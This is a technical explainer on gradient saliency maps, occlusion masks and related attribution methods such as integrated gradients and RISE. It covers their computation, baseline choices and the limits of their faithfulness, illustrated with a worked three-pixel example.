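# Gradient saliency maps and occlusion masks: making them, stabilising them and testing whether they reflect the model

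## What saliency maps and occlusion masks are

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an image matters to one output of a trained neural network, usually its score for a class such as "dog". An occlusion mask marks which parts of the image to cover, and the resulting change in the output shows what those parts contributed. Both tools belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Researchers use them to find out why a classifier made a mistake, or to catch one that relies on a coincidental pattern in its training images. Vision scientists also use "saliency map" for a map of where people look first, which need not match a map of what matters to a network.

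### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness values of all the pixels in an image and returns one number per class. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* took pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers. It returned 1,000 probabilities, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network does this in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, using weights learned in training. Most layers then pass each sum z through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(z, 0), leaving positive numbers unchanged and turning negative ones into zero.

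The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Two classes with logits 2 and 0 get probabilities of about 88% and 12%. If the second logit falls to −2, the first class rises to about 98%, although its own logit is unchanged. Because a class can gain probability merely when another class's logit falls, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked with logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

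The derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel changes and all the others stay fixed. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03, the derivative is about 3. A negative derivative means that brightening the pixel lowers the logit. In a linear model, which is one weighted sum with no ReLUs, each derivative is just the pixel's weight, so a map of the derivatives is the same for every image. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, took this as a sign that derivatives alone cannot be what people mean by saliency. In a network with ReLUs, the derivatives depend on the image. Each one describes the network only near that image and may be quite different for a slightly different image.

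An attribution gives each input pixel a score meant to measure how much that pixel matters to one output of the model. A saliency map is an attribution drawn as an image. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also applies the term "attribution" to scores for training examples and for a model's internal components, but here it always means scores for pixels or other input features.

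### A small change or a missing region

"How much the pixel matters" can mean two things. One is how the output changes if the pixel changes slightly, which the derivative measures. In December 2013, Simonyan and colleagues proposed drawing the derivatives of a class score as an image, a gradient map. (They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique on Bayesian classifiers in 2010.) They interpreted a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs to change least to move the score most, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. The map takes little compute because a single backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives.

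Occlusion instead tests what happens when a whole region of the image is hidden. Zeiler and Fergus posted their paper a month earlier, though it is usually cited by its 2014 publication date. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position, to find out whether the network was locating the object or just using the surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still in view the top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer responded to text on the car, but the final output was most sensitive to the wheel, so strong activity inside a network is apparently a poor guide to what its answer depends on.

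The two questions can have different answers even in a model with no hidden layers. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a formula that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 euros of the final capital and the second for only 10,000, so removing the first would reduce the total much more. Both rankings are right, because the derivatives show where to put the next euro and the contributions show where the money came from.

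According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), derivatives have well-understood properties and need no reference value. However, they only cover infinitesimal changes. Switching features off is closer to what people naturally want explained, but it takes more computation and someone has to decide what "off" means.

Removing a pixel from an image is awkward because a classifier expects a value at every pixel, and black is a colour like any other. The replacement values come from a baseline image, which stands for absent information and may be, for instance, black, blurred or noise. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest choosing the baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they used an all-black image, since the background there is black.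 In a photograph of a black cat, however, replacing a black pixel with black would change nothing, no matter how much the cat's colour mattered to the network.

A mask records which pixels to remove. It is a grid of values from 0 to 1, one for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with the baseline image. A value m in between blends the two:

new pixel = m · original pixel + (1 − m) · baseline pixel

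The grey square is a simple mask, with zeros inside the square and ones everywhere else. Fong and Vedaldi used an optimiser to search for the mask instead of sliding a fixed shape across the image. In their masks, 1 also means "keep". This convention is worth checking in any paper, because *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 to mark the pixels to suppress.

Methods disagree, as one would expect with so many choices open. Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every method rests on assumptions, including some about the baseline, and that these should be stated whenever a map is published. Two maps can therefore disagree without either containing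 an error, because they may measure different things.

### Explaining a model and learning about the data

People also make maps for two purposes, and the difference matters more than the choice of method. Some want to explain one trained model, such as why a classifier called a particular picture a leopard. Others want to use the model as an instrument for learning about the world. Raghu and Schmidt (2020), in *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, give the example of a network that predicts a protein's properties from its amino-acid sequence. The prediction is useful, but the biologist really wants to know how the sequence gives rise to the function, and an attribution seems to offer a way to investigate this.

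Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed that the two purposes can call for different attributions. They used tabular data and Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features by averaging over all the orders in which one could add them. One version of the calculation ignores correlations between features and the other respects them. For a model of loan defaults, the version that ignores correlations guided rejected applicants better, because setting its top-ranked features to their average values cut the predicted risk much faster. The researchers then used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the version that respects correlations found more of the 40. It spreads credit over related genes, including genes that the fitted model ignores, which helps in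 a search for causes but makes the explanation of the model less accurate.

Gradient maps and occlusion masks are tools of the first sort, since both record how one model responds to altered pixels. Such a record can be accurate and still mislead about the data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a model has to predict Y from two measurements, X1 and X2. X2 is noise unrelated to Y, and it contaminates X1, so that X1 = Y − X2. The best predictor adds the two, because X1 + X2 = Y exactly. Both derivatives are 1, so an attribution gives X2 as much weight as X1. This describes the model correctly, because changing X2 alone changes the output. But anyone who read the attribution as a list of things related to Y would wrongly conclude that X2 is one of them. Haufe and colleagues call X2 a suppressor variable, and they think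 lighting or weather can be suppressors in photographs when a network has to correct for them to recognise the object correctly.

Many different models can fit the same data, which is a further obstacle for those who treat the model as an instrument. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained several kinds of network to predict people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images seemed. The good ones reached about 80% of the noise ceiling, the highest correlation possible given how inconsistent the ratings were. Retraining the same architecture from a new random start typically gave similar maps, but different architectures mostly gave different ones, even when they predicted the ratings equally well. A psychologist who wanted to know which parts of an image people react to would therefore get different answers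 from different architectures, and could not use the quality of their predictions to choose between them.

### Why a convincing map is weak evidence

A map is faithful if its scores match what changes the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, separately uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. People tend to judge a map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves, so a radiologist is likely to trust one that highlights the tumour. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of maps for mammography, therefore tests separately whether the classifier uses the lesion at all. It fills in the lesion using the surrounding tissue and compares the drop in the classifier's score with the drop from filling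 in patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.

The model may well be using cues that no person would think of. *Seeing Why* (2026), a study of quantum and optical image classifiers, found that one model's evidence for "leopard" ran along the top edge of the pictures. The leopard photographs had a dark top row, and the other classes did not. For leopards, a median of 89% of the net evidence lay in a border two pixels wide. When the researchers blanked that border, the model's accuracy on leopards fell to 10%, and its overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%. These drops make the odd-looking map believable, whereas a map that picked out the leopards' spots would have looked plausible but been wrong about this model.

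Without that second step, even a map that highlights a real shortcut may do so for the wrong reason. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80% of a set of dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. The networks exploited the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of how well they separate the classes (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), was 0.92 on test pictures with the same pattern and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in these networks, but they also highlighted it in networks trained on evenly spread watermarks and in networks trained without any watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while its usefulness as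 a clue in training explained at most 3%.

Some of this highlighting may be faithful to the model. The networks that had never seen a watermark did somewhat worse on pictures where most of the dogs carried one (0.85, against 0.90 on clean pictures), so the watermark was presumably disturbing their output. That explanation fits the networks trained on evenly spread watermarks less well, because their scores hardly changed between test sets and their maps still highlighted the same place. At the very least, an engineer cannot conclude from a bright watermark on a map that the network has learned to rely on it.

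### A three-pixel example

Real networks are too large for anyone to know in advance what the right map is, so it helps to have a classifier that fits on one line. Take an image of three pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a single logit:

f = min(x1 + x2, 1) + 0.5·x3

The image is all white, (1, 1, 1), and its output is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The baseline image is black, (0, 0, 0), and its output is 0. Either pixel 1 or pixel 2 alone is enough to bring the first term to its maximum of 1, much as one visible eye might be enough for a network to recognise a face. Pixel 3 contributes independently of the other two.

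This example takes its first two pixels from a small network that Shrikumar and colleagues used to show where attribution methods go wrong, and adds a third. The function is a ReLU network because min(x1 + x2, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). A mask for this image is a list of three numbers. For instance, (1, 0, 1) keeps pixels 1 and 3 and turns pixel 2 black.

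## Computing a gradient map

Making a gradient map involves choosing an output of the network, running a backward pass to get its derivative with respect to every input value, merging the colour channels, deciding whether to keep the signs, and scaling the numbers for display. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit of one class and kept the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's red, green and blue values. Later researchers have varied every step, and each variation can change the picture.

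### Choosing the output

The usual candidates are the logit of a class, z_c, and its probability, p_c. Applying the chain rule to softmax gives

∇p_c = p_c · (∇z_c − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j)

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the pixels and the sum runs over all the classes. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, use this equation to show that the probability gradient vanishes at both extremes. When p_c is near 0, so is the factor in front. When p_c is near 1, the other probabilities are near 0, the sum is almost equal to ∇z_c, and the bracket cancels. With two classes the right-hand side becomes p_1 · p_2 · (∇z_1 − ∇z_2). For logits of 2 and 0 the factor p_1 · p_2 is about 0.1, and for logits of 10 and 0 it is about 0.00005, so the pictures that a network is surest about have the smallest probability gradients.

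This is the standard argument for logits, which most researchers use, but it is weaker than it looks for a single plain gradient map. People normally divide a map by its largest value before displaying it, which removes any factor common to all the pixels, so the shrinkage only matters if the numbers become too small for the computer to represent accurately. The scaled map depends only on the bracket, in which softmax subtracts a weighted average of all the classes' gradients from the gradient of class c. The gradient of log p_c is this bracket, so probability and log-probability give the same plain gradient map once scaled. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, could barely see a difference between the two in their example of Grad-CAM, a coarse map made from a late layer's features. They did see one in a variant that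 adds up gradients over a series of inputs, where p_c changes from one input to the next.

The subtraction matters because adding the same function g of the image to every logit changes every logit gradient by ∇g but leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The function g can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* and conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own".

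The three-pixel classifier illustrates this if it has two classes, A with logit f and B with a logit fixed at 0. Subtracting 0.5·x3 from both logits makes A's min(x1 + x2, 1) and B's −0.5·x3. The difference between them is still f, so the class probabilities stay the same for every image. But the derivative of A's logit with respect to pixel 3 falls from 0.5 to 0, so the pixel disappears from A's map even though it influences the classification as much as before.

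This proves that training allows the logit gradients to be arbitrary, but not that they are arbitrary in ordinary networks. The maps from ordinary networks often look sensible, and Srinivas and Fleuret try to explain why. They hypothesise that a network's logits also encode, as a by-product, how likely an image is among images of the class. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that pushed the logits towards encoding this likelihood. The maps became more structured, though accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Pushing the logits the other way made the maps worse. If the hypothesis is right, a logit map partly reflects what the network has learned about how a class looks, including features that do not help distinguish it from other classes.

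Differentiating the difference between two logits, z_a − z_b, cancels g and so compares classes more reliably than two separate logit maps side by side. Lerma and Lucas describe the extreme case, in which a pixel raises all the logits at the same rate. Such a pixel may be bright in every class's map yet have no effect on any probability. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) makes the same correction to coarse maps of the Grad-CAM type by mapping why the model favours one class over a competitor. It also notes that a yes-or-no classifier with a single logit needs no correction, because that logit already compares the two classes.

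The gradient of the probability compares a class with all its rivals at once. The bracket in its formula equals Σ_j p_j (∇z_c − ∇z_j), an average of the pairwise differences, weighted towards the most likely rivals. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) accepts this as a real advantage of probability gradients but questions the experiments that favour them. Those experiments scored the maps by their effect on the probability, and a map derived from the probability should obviously do better on that measure than one derived from a logit.

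### From derivatives to a picture

The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the pixels, with the trained weights held fixed. At a weighted sum, it multiplies the derivative by the weight. At a ReLU, it passes the derivative on if the ReLU's input was positive for this image and otherwise replaces it with zero. At a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, it sends the derivative to the position that value came from.

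In the three-pixel example, the first term is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). For the all-white image, the ReLU's input is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, where its slope is zero, so the derivatives for pixels 1 and 2 are zero. Pixel 3 contributes directly to the output with a weight of 0.5, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0.5).

Some older methods change the rule for backpropagating through a ReLU. As Simonyan and colleagues explain, the "deconvolutional" method of Zeiler and Fergus sets negative values in the backward signal to zero, whether or not the ReLU was active in the forward pass. The resulting maps often look cleaner, but they are not derivatives of the output.

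A colour image has three derivatives per pixel. Suppose they are 3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude, which is 3 and shows that the output is sensitive to some change in the pixel's colour. Adding the three gives 0, because brightening all the channels equally would not change the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) combined each pixel's channels in integrated gradients, the method they introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Adding the channels in that method has the advantage of keeping the total attribution unchanged.

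The next choice is between signed and absolute values. Sundararajan and colleagues mapped attributions for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, colouring positive values green and negative ones red. The lesions had positive rims and negative interiors, which they took to mean that the network focused on the lesions' boundaries. With absolute values, rim and interior might have merged into one bright spot.

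Signs are easy to misread. A dark pixel with a negative derivative, such as one in the pupil of an eye, may support the class by being dark. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can turn a positive value in the map negative. *How to Probe* (2025) concludes that positive and negative attributions cannot be expected to be well calibrated in a network trained with the usual softmax loss. It proposes training the last layer with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and so penalises the network for raising the logits of the wrong classes.

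Scaling is the step people are least likely to report. Dividing each map by its largest value makes a map whose strongest derivative is 0.001 look as vivid as one whose strongest is 10, so readers can't use brightness to tell which of two images had the larger derivatives. Sundararajan and colleagues displayed some of their maps by multiplying the photograph by the attributions. These pictures look attractive, but a black pixel stays black whatever its score. Sarpong and Commey therefore include the display in their reporting checklist, and ask authors to report any normalising, clipping, smoothing or thresholding, as well as the output they differentiated.

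Thresholding a map can help locate objects. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues modelled an object's colours from the top 5% of pixels in the map and the background's colours from the bottom 30%. They then used these colours to fill in the rest of the object, since the map might cover only its most distinctive part. With five guesses per image, they were wrong on 46.4% of test images in the ImageNet localisation challenge, against 29.9% for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on class labels, without bounding boxes. It supports their expectation that large derivatives tend to fall on or near objects, which makes the maps plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model.

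### Saturation

The gradient (0, 0, 0.5) is zero for pixels 1 and 2, although together they account for 1.0 of the output of 1.5. Their term has reached its maximum, and a small change to either pixel doesn't affect it. This is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a one-input network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the derivative at x = 2 is 0 even though x is responsible for the entire rise. The gradient therefore lacks a property they call sensitivity: if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. They say that in practice this makes gradients highlight irrelevant features.

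A function can saturate without becoming perfectly flat. Sarpong and Commey use 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a derivative of only 0.034 at x = 1.

The zero gradients are still accurate for each pixel on its own. Either pixel is enough for the maximum output of 1.5, so even the largest possible change to one of them, turning it black, has no effect. The output falls to 0.5 only when both go black, which can only be found by changing several pixels together.

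An early attempt to turn derivatives into contributions was gradient times input:

score of pixel i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at the image stays the same all the way to zero. For the two investments in the earlier example, it gives the exact contributions of 105,000 and 10,000 euros because the formula there is linear. For the white image it gives (0, 0, 0.5) again, because a zero derivative multiplied by the pixel value is still zero.

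These scores add up to 0.5, but the output is 1.5. A ReLU network behaves like a linear function near any one image, so its output there equals the sum of the scores plus a constant. The constant comes from the biases, the fixed numbers that a network adds to its weighted sums. In the three-pixel example it is 1, which is the part of the output that pixels 1 and 2 should have shared. Without biases the constant is zero, and the scores add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey are therefore a little too strict when they write that gradient times input is complete only when the function is linear, where "complete" means that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.

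Biases can also inflate a score. The function ReLU(x − 10) outputs only 0.1 at x = 10.1, but gradient times input gives x a score of 10.1. The bias of −10 accounts for the difference. Shrikumar and colleagues criticise the method for such results and propose DeepLIFT, which compares every unit's activity with its activity for the baseline, so it can assign credit where the derivative is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. They wanted a method that handles saturation and is also "implementation invariant", meaning that it depends only on the function, not on how the network is built.

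### Integrated gradients

Their solution is to fade the image in from the baseline and average the gradients along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The integral is the average derivative with respect to pixel i along the straight line from baseline to image, and the factor in front is the change in that pixel's value between the two.

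On the way from black to white, the three-pixel image is (α, α, α) and the model's output is min(2α, 1) + 0.5α. The derivatives for pixels 1 and 2 are both 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each averages 0.5. The derivative for pixel 3 is 0.5 throughout. Each pixel's value changes by 1, so the integrated gradients are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

These add up to 1.5, as completeness requires. In each small step along the line, the output changes by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's derivative times its change in value. Adding up the steps shows that the total change in the output equals the sum of the integrated gradients. Completeness also guarantees sensitivity, because if only one pixel differs from the baseline, its attribution must equal the whole difference in output.

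According to Sarpong and Commey's comparison of methods, integrated gradients has several further properties. A pixel that the function does not depend on gets zero attribution, and the attribution of a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Plain gradients and gradient times input also have both properties and are implementation invariant too. With integrated gradients, interchangeable pixels, such as pixels 1 and 2, also get equal attributions if they have equal values in the image and in the baseline.

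That last property singles out the straight line. Brightening pixel 1 fully, then pixel 2, then pixel 3, and adding up the derivatives along that route would give scores of (1, 0, 0.5), which also add up to 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Shapley values, which average over all such orders, also treat them alike but can give different scores. For min(x1, x2) with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assign everything to x1, the smaller value all along the line, while the Shapley method assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

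A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, and that 100 to 1,000 were enough for a translation network. It recommends checking that the scores add up to the difference in outputs and using more steps if they do not. With five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the three-pixel example gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), which falls short by 0.2. With a single step at α = 1, it gives (0, 0, 0.5), the same as gradient times input, because the baseline is all zeros. The check detects errors in the integration but not a badly chosen baseline.

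For methods that integrate gradients along a path, the balance favours probabilities over logits, the reverse of the case for gradients taken at the image alone. A probability that has flattened out at the image must still change somewhere along the path, so its vanishing gradient at the image does less harm. Lerma and Lucas also point out that integrated gradients lose their implementation invariance on logits, if two networks count as the same whenever their probabilities agree. They therefore recommend probabilities for path methods and logits for methods like Grad-CAM, which use only the gradient at the image. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) gives some support for using probabilities with path methods. Switching a variant of integrated gradients from probabilities to logits worsened its score on a measure based on adding and removing pixels,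 in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. If that measure tracks the probability, as such measures usually do, the result is open to the same objection as the experiments on contrasting classes.

### The constant-shift test

Integrated gradients depend on the baseline, and gradient times input has an implicit one because it treats zero as the absence of a pixel. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) devised a test that exposes this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every value, so that black was −1 and white was 0, and changed only the first layer's biases to compensate. If a unit computes w·x + b and every input shifts by m, changing the bias to b − w·m keeps the result the same. The two networks therefore have the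 same weights and give the same answer for every digit.

Plain gradients came out identical for the two networks. Gradient times input did not, and neither did integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. With the darkest pixel value as the baseline, integrated gradients were unaffected by the shift. The three-pixel example behaves in the same way. After the shift, the white image is (0, 0, 0) and the black one is (−1, −1, −1):

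| Map of the white image | Values from 0 to 1 | Values from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

In the third row, the baseline of zeros represents a white image instead of a black one. The input is the same white image, so there is no difference to attribute.

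Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number. Even the darkest-value baseline failed, and the pattern appeared in the maps. They also designed a shift to make the gradient-times-input map for one chosen digit look like a hand-drawn cat. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input, passed whenever the method they applied it to passed, and failed otherwise.

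They count these results against the methods, but the checkerboard result comes from choosing the baseline by its pixel values instead of by what it depicts. A uniform image at the darkest value no longer represents black for the second network, because black has become a checkerboard too. If the baseline is shifted together with the images, x − x′ stays the same and so do the integrated gradients. Suppose only pixel 1 of the three moves down by 1. The darkest-value rule then gives a baseline of (−1, −1, −1) and scores of about (0.67, 1.33, 1). The true black image is now (−1, 0, 0), and using it as the baseline gives scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) again.

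Even a baseline with a clear meaning is a choice, and the attributions depend on it. Sarpong and Commey give the example of x1·x2 at (1, 1). Each input gets one half when measured from (0, 0), but x2 gets everything when measured from (1, 0), since x1 has not changed. They regard this dependence as correct behaviour, as long as researchers state their baseline and do not present the result as the one true attribution. According to a comparison they cite, switching between zero and average-image baselines can change the sign of most features' scores.

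Researchers disagree on which baseline to use for photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend black, if the network's score for it is near zero, and note that noise would also work. Sarpong and Commey consider a baseline of zeros "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred copy or an average image, partly because of cases like the black cat. An input of zeros is also not always black. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from their inputs, so for their network zeros represented the average photograph.

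## Covering parts of the image and optimising a mask

An occlusion test can detect evidence that a gradient misses because of saturation, but it requires running the network again for every mask. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible masks even if each pixel is fully kept or fully covered. Researchers therefore slide a patch over the image, sample masks at random, or use an optimiser to search for a good one.

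### Sliding a patch

The simplest method, from Zeiler and Fergus, slides a square across the image and uses the drop in the class score at each position as the attribution. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used a grey square of 29 by 29 pixels and moved it three pixels at a time. This gives 66 positions in each direction, requiring 4,356 runs of the network per image. They enlarged the 66-by-66 grid of drops to the size of the image.

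In the three-pixel example, covering pixel 1 or pixel 2 alone changes nothing and covering pixel 3 lowers the output by 0.5, so a patch one pixel wide gives scores of (0, 0, 0.5), the same as the gradient. A patch two pixels wide does better, because covering pixels 1 and 2 lowers the output by 1.0, while covering pixels 2 and 3 lowers it by 0.5. This works only because the two interchangeable pixels are neighbours. A photograph of two dogs standing apart has the same problem, because a patch that hides either dog leaves the other in view.

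### Random masks

Covering several places at once gets around this. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do it at random. Their method, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, draws thousands of masks, runs the network on each masked image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high:

score of pixel i = (1 / (N · p)) · Σ_k f(image under mask k) · m_k,i

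Here N is the number of masks, p is the probability that a mask keeps a given pixel, and m_k,i is the value of mask k at pixel i. Multiplying the image by a mask sets the covered pixels to zero. If every mask value is 0 or 1, the formula estimates the average output over the masks that keep pixel i, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows.

The three-pixel image has only eight such masks, so there is no need to sample. With p = 0.5, the average output over the four masks that keep pixel 1 is (1 + 1.5 + 1 + 1.5) / 4 = 1.25. Pixels 2 and 3 also get 1.25. A fourth pixel that had no effect would get 1.0, the average over all the masks. A RISE score of 1.0 here therefore means that a pixel is irrelevant, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

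The equal scores depend on p. If the masks keep 90% of the pixels, pixels 1 and 2 score 1.45 and pixel 3 scores 1.49. If they keep only 10%, pixels 1 and 2 score 1.05 and pixel 3 scores 0.69. When most of the image is visible, neither pixel 1 nor pixel 2 matters much, because if one is hidden the other is usually still visible. When little is visible, each is often the only one of the two left. This supports Sarpong and Commey's recommendation that authors report the distribution of the masks as one of their assumptions.

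For photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by drawing a grid of 7 by 7 cells, enlarging it to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifting it by a random amount. Masking pixels independently would give far more possible masks to sample from, and could create fine-grained patterns that might change the network's output for reasons unrelated to the missing content. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. Some of the maps still had noise in the background, especially when the objects varied in size.

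RISE needs only the network's outputs, so it works on a model whose weights are secret. In one example in *RISE*, a network given a photograph of several sheep also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, and the map for "sheep" highlighted the white ones. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control for methods that use the network's internals, since a method that does no better than RISE has gained nothing from that access.

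In *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views*, Duan, Jin and colleagues (2026) adapted random masks to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They wanted to learn whether a two-armed robot with a camera on each wrist also needs one on its head. These models give no class probability, so they measured how much the planned movement changed when part of the view was covered. They scored each grid cell by averaging this change over the masks that covered the cell, instead of those that left it visible. They used 512 masks on a 14-by-14 grid, masked one camera's image at a time and filled the covered areas with that image's average colour.

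At one step of a basket-stacking task, the wrist cameras accounted for 59% and 26% of the sensitivity and the head camera for 14%. Duan and colleagues warn that such maps describe a single step and are not evidence about whether the robot succeeds. Their own trials on the basket task support this warning, since adding a cropped head view to wide-angle wrist cameras raised the average score by 21 points out of 100, though there were few trials.

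Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, looked for a link between their maps and task success. They used 100 masks on a 7-by-7 grid with a blurred fill, and calculated how much of the highest-scoring area fell on things that should not matter, such as walls, reflections and stray objects. Across 41 simulated tasks, each run with five random seeds, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate. The correlation is strong but should be discounted somewhat, because −0.77 is the strongest result from five cut-offs for "highest-scoring", although the others were also negative. Part of it may also reflect the gap between tasks the model had trained on, where it succeeded 59% of the time, and new ones, where it succeeded 24% of the time. Each map took about 5.2 seconds, against 0.08 seconds for a single decision, so the method suits later analysis better than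 live monitoring.

### What to fill the gap with

All these methods depend on the baseline image that fills the covered pixels. Fong and Vedaldi consider a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. Agarwal and Nguyen add a fourth option, an inpainter, which is a generative model that paints plausible content into the hole. They compared all four on 1,000 pictures of birds by filling in the whole bird and asking a classifier what it saw:

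| Fill over the bird | Pictures still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original picture) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted content | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur removes fine texture but keeps colours and rough shapes, which were apparently enough for the classifier to identify the bird correctly in a quarter of the pictures. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the whole image in 2,000 other pictures, a classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. A blurred baseline therefore understates the importance of anything that survives blurring, such as a large patch of distinctive colour.

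A grey fill hides the bird's colours but leaves its outline. Accuracy was lowest with the noise fill, but this doesn't show that noise is the best fill, because the noise itself may have confused the classifier. Even a fill that hid the bird completely would not necessarily reduce accuracy to zero, because the branch or water around a bird, which none of the fills changed, is a real clue to its species.

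In another of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a classifier gave a picture of a freight car a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square reduced this to 0.391, while greying out irregular pieces of the background reduced it to 0.003, with the car still in view. The larger drop is more likely to have happened because the classifier had not been trained on pictures with grey holes than because the background mattered more than the car. Its output for such a picture is therefore poor evidence of how it handles ordinary ones.

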